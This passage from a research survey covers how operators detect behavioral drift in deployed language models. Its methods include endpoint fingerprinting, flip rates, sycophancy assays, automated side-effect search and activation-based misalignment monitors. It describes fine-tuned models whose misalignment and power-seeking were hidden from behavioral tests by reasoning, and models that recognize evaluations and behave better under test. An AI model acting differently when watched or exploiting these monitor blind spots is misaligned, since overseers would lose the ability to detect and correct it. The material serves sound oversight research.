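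They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days, so confirming a change took four days or more. Eight endpoints met this condition. For one of them, Together AI's changelog shows that on January 29, 2026, the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven changes have no direct confirmation.

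### Fingerprints from a fixed set of prompts

B3IT has to find new prompts for each model, and possibly again after each change. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same prompts for every endpoint. It sends 800 requests, each involving only a few tokens, and converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. These vectors make up the endpoint's fingerprint. The monitor compares each new fingerprint with the baseline by the energy distance, which for each prompt is

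2 × average distance between the two sets − average distance within the first − average distance within the second

The method adds up the results for all the prompts and computes a p-value with a permutation test. It then accumulates evidence from one fingerprint to the next, so a change too small to detect in one comparison can still raise an alarm later. After an alarm, the newest fingerprint becomes the baseline.

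In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the serving software, the numerical precision or the temperature. The monitor caught every change at the next hourly fingerprint except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints. On commercial endpoints for the open model Kimi K2 in November 2025, the monitor recorded no changes at Moonshot, the model's developer. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint raised an alarm. Providers may spread requests over different kinds of hardware, and an endpoint that varies this much has no stable baseline for detecting other changes.

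Fixed prompts can also be much simpler. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colors, because models differ in which options they favor. Five such prompts with 50 replies each gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of four current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per check. This result is for detecting that one model has replaced another, which is easier than detecting a small update to the same model.

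| Method | Access needed | Requests for one check | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | Laboratory sensitivity | Results on commercial endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | about 250 | $146 | AUC 0.67 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 in the laboratory, 24 in the field | $0.14 | AUC 0.92 | 37 suspected changes, none confirmed |
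| B3IT | Text, with the first token visible | 15 | $2.20 | AUC 0.90 (extended benchmark) | 8 suspected changes, 1 matched a changelog |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Not reported | All but one change caught at the next check | 1 alarm confirmed by the provider |

The first three costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. Log-probability tracking is the cheapest method where the API allows it, and B3IT costs nearly as little without needing special access. Stability Monitor needs over 50 times as many requests as B3IT, but its prompts stay the same after a change, which makes a long record easier to interpret. The AUC figures describe how well a method separates altered models from unaltered ones over a chosen mix of alterations, not the minimum drift it can detect in refusals or any other behavior.

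### A changed distribution is not worse behavior

An alarm can be correct without showing that the model's answers have become worse. In December 2025, Stability Monitor detected a change at the host Parasail, whose staff explained that a machine had failed and they had switched to another hardware provider. This was the only alarm that a provider confirmed to Leshin and colleagues. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability monitor raised a similar alarm at the host Chutes when the names of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

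A harmless change can even produce one of the largest possible readings. Suppose a model begins its answer to a prompt with "Sure" half the time and "Certainly" the other half. If new hardware rounds slightly differently and the model now always begins with "Certainly", B3IT's distance for that prompt goes from about 0 to 0.5, although the rest of the answer may be just as good. Ordinary serving noise also has the most effect on near-ties. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it significantly affects probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those close to 0 or 1.

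The size of the distance is also not a reliable measure of harm. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of the same model on coding problems, the distance between the versions' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Two versions that each solved fewer than 10% of the problems were still far apart, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

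The opposite error, missing a harmful change, is more dangerous. Suppose a provider accidentally turns off a filter that blocks requests for help with building weapons. The filter never acted on the letter "x" or on a request to pick a color, so the responses to those prompts stay the same and none of these monitors would raise an alarm. Using relevant prompts would help only if harmful replies were common enough to appear in the sample. If a change causes a harmful reply to one in 1,000 such requests, a sample of 250 will contain no harmful reply 78% of the time.

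Changes to the weights are harder to hide, because training a model on one subject usually shifts its output on others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. If no alarm is raised, that is therefore some evidence against a substantial retraining. It is weaker evidence against a light LoRA update, and almost no evidence about filters, long sessions or stored memory, because a one-token request in a fresh session does not test them.

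Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a test that averages over all replies would measure only 16% of the full difference. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated hosts that sent some requests to a substitute model. Their method detected this 95% of the time only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

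That method also shows that a tester can choose which changes to ignore. It uses questions about obscure numerical facts that a model answers the same way every time, even if wrongly. With different system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, it raised no false alarms in 30 trials with an unchanged model and detected all 60 substitutions. Model Equality Testing also detected all 60, but raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 trials with the unchanged model. Fang and colleagues count those 29 alarms as errors because they want to know whether a host has swapped the model. An operator watching for drift might want some of those alarms, since a changed system prompt can alter behavior as much as a changed model.

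When any of these measures crosses its threshold, an investigation is easier to defend than a halt. Chauvin and colleagues propose using log-probability tracking this way, as a cheap check that runs often and prompts a fuller examination when it detects a change. That examination has to include tests of the behaviors that matter. The operator also needs to run those tests on a schedule, because the cheap check may never detect the most harmful changes.

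## What an update made better or worse

When an operator tests particular behaviors before and after an update, the choice of test questions can determine whether the new version looks better or worse. This problem affected the best-known study of drift.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. If the questions are independent, the 95% margins of error are about 4 points for the first drop and 16 for the second, so neither is noise. The study went viral, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

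The first version of the study tested only 500 numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4's accuracy on these fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the correct answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their test, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. Their breakdown shows that accuracy fell on primes and rose on composites.

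| Numbers tested | Correct, March 2023 | Correct, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Chen and colleagues' composites were easier to identify than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95% of the composites in the range. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had a small factor that was easy to find. On this set, the March version could often tell composites from primes, while the June version hardly could, probably because it no longer wrote out its reasoning. The prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When Chen and colleagues left out that request, the March version scored only 60% and the June version 51%.

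The code failed because the June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that display well in a chat window but are not valid Python. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. With 50 problems, the margin of error on that 18-point gain is about 19 points, so the gain may be due to chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does with a particular prompt. The study shows that the same prompts produced very different behavior from the two snapshots, but it gives no good evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. A product that passed the model's code straight to an interpreter would still have stopped working. The prompt had also asked for code only, so the June version had become worse at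 following that instruction.

The June version was also harder to misuse. It directly answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21% (with a margin of error of about 9 points on the drop). When the questions came with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, direct answers fell from 78% to 31% (with a margin of about 12 points). GPT-3.5's direct answers to the plain questions rose from 2% to 8%. These results are too mixed to call the changes better or worse overall.

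### Old successes that now fail

An average also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. GPT-4's 33-point fall on the number test is a net figure. At least 476 of the 1,000 answers went from right to wrong, and at least 147 went from wrong to right.

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases, which gives

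new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Accuracy therefore rises whenever gains outnumber losses, however many losses there are. Researchers introduced the measure for image classifiers in 2021, and Xie and colleagues applied it to language-processing models the same year. In *MUSCLE* (2024), a study done largely at Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues extended it to tasks where the model writes out an answer. They fine-tuned older and newer versions of small open models on the same tasks. The table shows some of their results as cases per 1,000, rounded. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

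| Update | Test | Right before | Right after | Newly right | Newly wrong | Share of old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 267 | 299 | 148 | 116 | 43% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 245 | 331 | 171 | 85 | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 300 | 482 | 240 | 59 | 20% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 727 | 729 | 104 | 103 | 14% |

In the first row, accuracy rose by 3 points, yet the new version failed 43% of the problems that the old one had solved. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the margins of error are about 3 points for the rise in accuracy and 5 points for the 43%. In the last row, accuracy hardly changed, although about one in five answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

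Later figures need careful reading because some studies divide only by the old version's successes, as in the last column. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) does this for five updates within families of open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On the coding test HumanEval, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. On MBPP, a larger coding test, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Every update lost at least 5% of the old successes on each test.

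Sheng and Lu found that flips on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, fell mainly on questions that the old version had barely got right. Low confidence in the old version identified the flips with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84, so operators could concentrate on those questions. On HumanEval, a coding test, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is little better than guessing.

Randomness in a model's answers inflates the flip rate. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs of the same version would show negative flips on 16% of the questions (0.8 × 0.2) and just as many positive ones. A flip rate therefore needs its own null test, which compares two runs of an unchanged model. Chen and colleagues ran something close to one on GPT-3.5, using a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. The share of questions it answered changed little, from 94% in March to 97% in June, but about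 27% of its opinions changed. Two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions in March and 7.0% in June, so most of the change was real.

Developers can also set a limit on the flip rate. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues required the rate to be zero or at most a set constant while they trained the new model. For a deployed model that samples its answers, a limit of zero would raise an alarm even without an update, so the limit has to be higher than the flip rate in the null test.

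A developer can reduce negative flips by training the new version to agree more with the old one, which cut them by up to 40% in Echterhoff and colleagues' tests. A customer who still has access to the old version could send some requests back to it. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of questions most likely to have flipped. It produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, for only one of the three updates they describe, because the old version also gets some questions wrong that the new version answers correctly.

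### Following behavior over months

Many behaviors that operators worry about can't be scored against an answer key. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. In each test, another AI model played such a user for 20 turns. Graders scored every reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

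The comparison over time used a dated version of GPT-5 as the grader and took its August 2025 baseline from SpiralBench, an earlier project with the same design. In August, the model behind OpenAI's alias gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior. In early October, on the same 14 opening prompts, protective behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same, which makes it a useful control, since a change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models.

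Fourteen prompts are too few to establish the exact ratio, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal was also an improvement, so a tripwire triggered by any large change would have halted the safer version. A tripwire on such a score should therefore trigger only when the score moves in the harmful direction.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that results from the API may not hold for the chat interface. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed less through the API, though the difference was smaller. The human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviors, but the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

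Kaplan points out that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues state how small a change they could have detected. The omission matters little for a tenfold reversal but more for gradual shifts. *Changing Tunes*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks on 200 political questions covering 12 topics. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. Weekly measurements can show when a change happened, which two measurements months apart cannot. The answers also became more hedged over time. If earlier answers leaned left on average, more hedging alone would shift the scores to the right, so the drift may reflect growing caution more than a change in opinion.

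Repeated measurement has become cheap. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) sends fixed sets of prompts to models from many developers at a median cost of three cents per model. To keep scoring cheap, Parikh restricts some replies to one word and scores them by exact match. For open replies, AI judges apply codes that a person has written and checked against a sample. For coding agents, Parikh compares what the agent reported with a software record of what it did.

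One of these assays measures sycophancy, the excessive agreement that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. It uses questions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and compares how often a model agrees when the question is neutral and when it ends in "right?". Across 45 models, adding "right?" changed the agreement rate by between −32 and +32 points. The effect went from positive to negative over successive generations of each developer's models, from +4 to −28 points for GPT and from +7 to −32 for Claude. Newer models thus seem to resist requests for agreement, but all 45 models agreed more often when the question ended in "maybe?" than when it was neutral, by about 20 points on average.

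A monitor that used only one of these endings would give a misleading picture of sycophancy. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar problem in about 760,000 controlled trials with eleven leading models. The models that changed their answers most when a user asserted the opposite were generally not those that changed most when a user questioned the answer. A single rate of changed answers also combines corrected mistakes with abandoned correct answers.

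Parikh's comparisons across generations show a trend but can't isolate the effect of any one update, since newer models also differ in size and training. In another assay, users pressured models socially, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Fixed public prompts can also end up in training data, so Parikh recommends adding new ones.

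### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

Chen and colleagues also recorded the length of GPT-4's answers, which is how they noticed that its written reasoning had disappeared. A fixed set of tests measures only what its designers thought of. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use AI models to look for changes that the designers of such tests didn't think of.

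Their method gives both versions the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, one AI model reads about 20 answers from each version and describes in plain language how they differ. A second model then receives the description, a prompt that wasn't used to write it, and one version's answer to that prompt, without being told which version wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the first version. If the description captures a real and consistent difference, the ratings will separate the two versions. The model that wrote the descriptions then summarizes those that pass this test.

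To test the method, Pope and colleagues told a Gemini model to play 36 personas, such as a utilitarian or a music lover, one at a time. In every run, the method produced at least one description that identified the persona, even when the prompts were about other subjects.

They then edited ten facts directly in the weights of a Llama model. A fixed battery of tests for 135 personality traits suggested little else had changed, since the model's probability of agreeing with the test statements moved by only about 0.015 on average. Yet about 41 of the 135 descriptions based on the same traits passed, and others passed on two further sets of prompts. The edited model digressed into the politics of Albania and Belarus, turned ordinary questions into psychological questionnaires, and more readily justified deception. One edit had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to a question, which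 may explain part of this.

The method can also detect a difference in how a model answers even when its score barely changes. After another Llama model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, its agreement with narcissistic statements rose by only 0.04. A description still separated the old and new versions with an AUC of 0.90, because the old version answered bluntly and the new one analyzed the question step by step.

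A search this broad will produce false discoveries. If all 135 descriptions were worthless, about seven would still pass a test at the 5% level. Pope and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of descriptions

and accepts every description up to that rank. On average, this keeps the share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions to 5% or less, or about two of the 41. For a model that had been through training to forget Harry Potter, no description based on the personality traits passed, which suggests that the method does not invent differences freely. Comparing a model with itself would be a stricter check.

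This procedure controls the number of false descriptions, but an accepted description can still contain false claims. One that lists four differences can pass because one of them is real. The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the judge. For the edited model, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed with one judge, 14 with another and 17 with a third. Whether a tripwire based on the number of differences found is triggered would therefore depend partly on which judge is used.

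The search can also miss real changes. It found no side effects in the Harry Potter model on the personality prompts, but about 10 of 50 descriptions passed on prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people, religions and professions. On those prompts, the model gave vaguer and less accurate answers than before. Even with 400 ratings per description, the method reliably detects only differences with an AUC of roughly 0.62 or more. It is also likely to miss rare failures because it samples typical answers.

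The search and validation cost about $0.09 per description, or $12 for all 135, plus the cost of generating the answers. To apply the method to a commercial update, a customer would need access to the old version or a large store of its answers.

### Choosing what to monitor

Each of these quantities can stay still while something important changes.

| Quantity | What it detects | What it misses | Use in a tripwire |
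|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | A broad rise or fall across the battery | Opposite changes that cancel out | Easy to set, but insensitive to a decline in one area |
| Score for each dimension | Which behavior changed, and in which direction | Untested behaviors and wordings, and gains and losses within one dimension | Suitable for a limit on each important behavior |
| Negative flip rate | Old successes that now fail | Failures common to both versions, and how much harm each flip does | Suitable if the limit is above the null rate |
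| Discovered differences | Changes that nobody thought to test | Rare failures, and changes that the chosen prompts do not bring out | A reason to investigate, with no natural level for a halt |

The overall score is the weakest basis for a halt because it can hide a large drop in one dimension. If refusals of harmful requests are one of ten equally weighted dimensions and fall by 10 points while the other nine rise by 1 point each, the overall score falls by only 0.1 points. Separate scores would reveal the drop, but each added dimension adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent dimensions, each tested at the 5% level, an unchanged model would trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. Testing each dimension at 0.25% lowers this to about 5%, but each test then needs more questions to detect the same change.

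Flip rates suit tasks where users depend on particular results, such as a set of invoices that the old version read correctly. The operator can also set separate halt rules for some cases, since one newly wrong drug dose may justify a halt when fifty newly wrong trivia answers may not.

The operator can add a discovered difference to the battery by writing new probes for it, measuring it on prompts that the search did not use, and deciding how much of it is acceptable. That amount then becomes a preset limit for the next update, not for the one that revealed the difference.

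## Changes in disposition: answers and internal readings

Tests that compare the answers of two versions of a model can miss a change in disposition that doesn't show in them. Reasoning can keep such a change out of the answers, as it did for the model that Kaplan trained on harmful medical advice. Anyone with the model's weights can also look for the change inside the model.

### Taking an internal reading

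As a model processes text, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. These can serve as the coordinates of a point, which moves when the model changes. Researchers choose a direction that separates responses that show a trait from those that do not, and an internal reading measures how far the point has moved in that direction.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as malice. The model produces one set of replies that show the trait and another that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets. Researchers use a related direction, the Assistant Axis, to follow a model through long conversations.

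Trait-space monitoring, which Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) present in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, uses seven directions at once. They stand for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, five system prompts ask for it and five ask for its opposite. Each prompt comes with 30 questions, which gives 150 sets of activations on each side. The monitor reads them at one layer, at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. The direction is

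d = (average with the trait − average without it) / length of that difference

To measure drift, the monitor gives both versions the same 115 neutral prompts, averages their activations, and calculates

reading = (average for the new version − average for the baseline) · d

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. In a two-coordinate example, let d be (0.6, 0.8). A model that moves by (2, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A model that moves by (−4, 3) moves further, but its reading is zero because it moves at right angles to d.

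These directions influence behavior. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding a persona vector to a model's activations while it writes brings out the trait, and subtracting the vector suppresses it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), random directions of the same size had almost no effect on the trait, and the effect of the persona vectors was 3 to 10 times as large. But these results don't show that a model's activations move along such a direction only when the trait has changed.

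### Training on harmful advice in measured doses

Kaplan took internal readings and behavioral measurements on the same models. The study used Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. All versions of each model received the same amount of training on the same 6,000 medical questions. They differed only in the share of training answers that were subtly harmful, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

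The baseline is the version trained on correct advice alone, because even harmless training can change behavior. The correct-advice version's refusal rate on harmful requests was lower than the unmodified model's by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and 35 requests are too few to measure the differences precisely. A company that deploys such a version would still want the unmodified model as a second baseline, since the correct-advice baseline does not show this drop in refusals.

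The table shows drift on the self-interest battery in percentage points, with 95% intervals where the study reports them. Negative numbers mean less aligned answers. The last column shows how far Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved from the 0% version toward the 100% version.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
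| 25% | 0.0 (−2.3 to +2.6) | −4.7 | not trained | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 (−3.3 to +1.5) | −15.0 | not trained | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 (−3.2 to +1.4) | −30.4 (−39.7 to −21.2) | −18.6 (−26.4 to −10.0) | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 (−13.6 to −4.2) | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 (−16.5 to −7.9) | −42.9 (−53.5 to −31.7) | −30.6 | 100% |

At 75% harmful, the same weights showed a drift of about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 with it off. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because two later runs of the same version without reasoning gave 21 and 23 points, and the comparisons with reasoning on used different servers, which can add up to about 3 points of error. But the gap is far too large for either problem to explain. With reasoning on, drift became detectable only at 90% harmful.

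Harmful medical advice followed the same pattern. With reasoning off, the share of harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 8% when a quarter of the advice was harmful to 54% when all of it was. With reasoning on, that share never exceeded 7%.

The effect also appeared with financial advice. Llama's self-interest score was 41 points lower after training on risky advice than after training on prudent advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, the difference was 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11), and it was no longer detectable once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

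An overall score would not have shown the change. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, the fully harmful version scored 2.6 points lower across seven dimensions, with an interval from 8.2 lower to 2.4 higher. On self-interest alone, it scored about 18 points lower (interval about 7 to 30).

### Why reasoning hides the drift

Kaplan stopped the model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and had the model answer immediately, to find out how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift.

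| Reasoning limit | None | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift at 75% harmful | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Drift at 100% harmful | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |
| Aligned rate of the correct-advice version | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |

At 75% harmful, a limit of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) hid about four-fifths of the drift, although in most of these runs the model had not finished reasoning. At 100% harmful, it hid about half. The differences between the longer limits are small enough to be noise.

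Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler to test whether its content mattered. The first fillers were passages about planning a trip to Kyoto and about the water cycle, but most answers after the Kyoto passage were about the trip, so Kaplan switched to repeated dots and a repeated sentence about thinking carefully. At 75% harmful, drift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler, and 5 with the model's own reasoning. That reasoning clearly hid more of the drift than filler did. It is less certain that filler hid any, because only one of four comparisons with no reasoning gave an interval that excluded zero, and Kaplan added these comparisons after seeing the data.

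There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be right. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. If so, even a row of dots might partly return the model to a way of answering that the harmful data affected less.

Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training override the new tendency, which would explain why real reasoning hid more of the tendency than filler did.

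The remaining possibility is that reasoning makes every version more aligned, pushing scores toward the top of the scale, where differences shrink. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the narrowing. Reasoning raised the correct-advice version's aligned rate from 87.8% to 96.6%, which multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by about four. The same multiplication for the 75% version would have shrunk the 30-point gap to about 12 points, but the measured gap was 1 point.

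A direct test would be to train on the same answers with reasoning included and see whether the drift still disappears.

Replies seldom seem to combine misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan scored the end of the reasoning separately and found this combination in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version. In the fully harmful version, the reverse was more common, with aligned reasoning before a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 replies. This check is rough because Kaplan had validated the classifier only on answers.

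Reasoning does not always reduce misalignment. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested four models from the earlier Qwen3 family and found that turning on reasoning raised their misalignment rates. Operators therefore need to test models with reasoning on and off, particularly if they might shorten or disable it later to save money.

### Sensitive but not specific

The internal readings rose with the harmful share even where the answers given after reasoning had not changed. At a 75% harmful share, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way from its value in the 0% version to its value in the 100% version. Qwen's self-interest drift with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its full size. The two figures were further apart for Llama, at 94% for the reading and 61% for the behavior.

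But most of the movement in Qwen's power-seeking reading came from fine-tuning itself. Training on correct advice alone shifted the reading about twice as much as harmful answers did when added on top. That training had not made the model more self-interested. With reasoning off, the correct-advice version scored 5.0 points higher on self-interest than the unmodified model (95% interval 0.6 to 9.4). It also refused fewer harmful requests, so the reading may have tracked a real change in behavior, but not power-seeking.

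This makes it hard to set a halt threshold based on distance from the unmodified model. If the full shift counts as one unit, the correct-advice version is about 2 units away, the 25% version 2.2, the 75% version 2.7 and the fully harmful version 3. Any threshold below 2 would halt a version trained only on correct advice. A threshold of 2.5 would separate the 75% version from the correct-advice version, but an operator would have to train the correct-advice version first to know that.

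Chance differences between training runs further limit the precision. Two versions trained on the same harmful data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on power-seeking and by up to 22% on other traits. The 20% reading when a quarter of the training data was harmful is barely larger than this noise. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone are much too narrow. The noise estimate itself comes from only three pairs of training runs.

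Other studies find that training leaves traces unrelated to its content. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained copies of five models on either correct or incorrect answers. A simple classifier could detect the fine-tuning almost perfectly from the activations, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 versions of a small Qwen model toward different traits. About half the length of each version's movement lay along one direction shared by all 24.

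Behavior can also shift without any signal in the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how likely a model was to name particular animals and reports irregular shifts even after training on data with no intended preference. It recommends comparing a suspect training run with a neutral one, as Kaplan does.

### Turning internal readings into an alarm

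Nghiem and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using the pattern across all seven readings. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, some of them harmful. At regular checkpoints, they recorded the readings and the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then trained a statistical model to predict that share from the readings, and an alarm went off when the prediction exceeded 6%.

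On three new datasets, the alarm missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%, 95% interval 0.4 to 3.6%) and went off at 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%, interval 0.4 to 4.4%). A monitor based on a single direction, a reconstructed persona vector for evil, was nearly as sensitive, missing 8 dangerous checkpoints, but much less specific, with 64 false alarms (25.5%, interval 11.8 to 42.0%).

In a further test, similar to Kaplan's use of matched advice, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either reckless or safety-conscious replies to the same prompts about extreme sports. When Llama was trained on the safe replies, its readings moved 72% as far as they did with the reckless ones, but none of its answers became misaligned. Across the four models, the alarm missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and went off at 0.9% of safe ones, so it was responding to more than how far the readings moved.

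The 6% threshold came from comparing candidate levels on the original four datasets. A 5% threshold scored slightly higher on a measure that penalizes false alarms more than misses, but it missed 16% of dangerous checkpoints, while the 6% threshold missed 8%. This justifies 6% as a level at which the detector works well, but it does not show that a model with 5% misaligned answers is safe to deploy.

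The alarm gave little advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the misaligned share passed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that it takes less computation than generating and judging answers at every checkpoint.

Some models may show an earlier signal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognizable features, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found a feature linked to toxic characters in fiction and other text. It became more active when 5% of the training data was harmful, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% harmful data for health advice and 75% for insecure code. But in Kaplan's study, the power-seeking reading had not changed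 at 7.5% harmful data, so an early warning may depend on which feature researchers track.

Internal alarms also need recalibration when conditions change. Nghiem and colleagues found that rewording the prompts that define the seven traits raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%. The alarm missed about 22% when training changed all the weights instead of a small added set. An alarm calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16% after recalibration. The alarm never went off for models that were already misaligned at the start. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) likewise leaves open whether a map of persona vectors remains valid after fine-tuning or applies to another model.

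These results may not carry over to a provider's ordinary updates. Kaplan tested two small models and caused the drift deliberately, and it is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger models. An ordinary update may change many things at once, with no matched harmless version for comparison. Customers who use a model through an API usually cannot read its activations. If the provider allows it, they can run the same battery with reasoning off. In Kaplan's study, this revealed much of what the internal readings did.

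### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave better in a test than with real users because it recognizes the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often do this. An update that only made a model better at spotting tests could therefore raise its safety scores without making it safer for users.

Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found several separate abilities that a single awareness score would conflate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on behavior mixed. One study it cites found that stated awareness had little effect on open reasoning models, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

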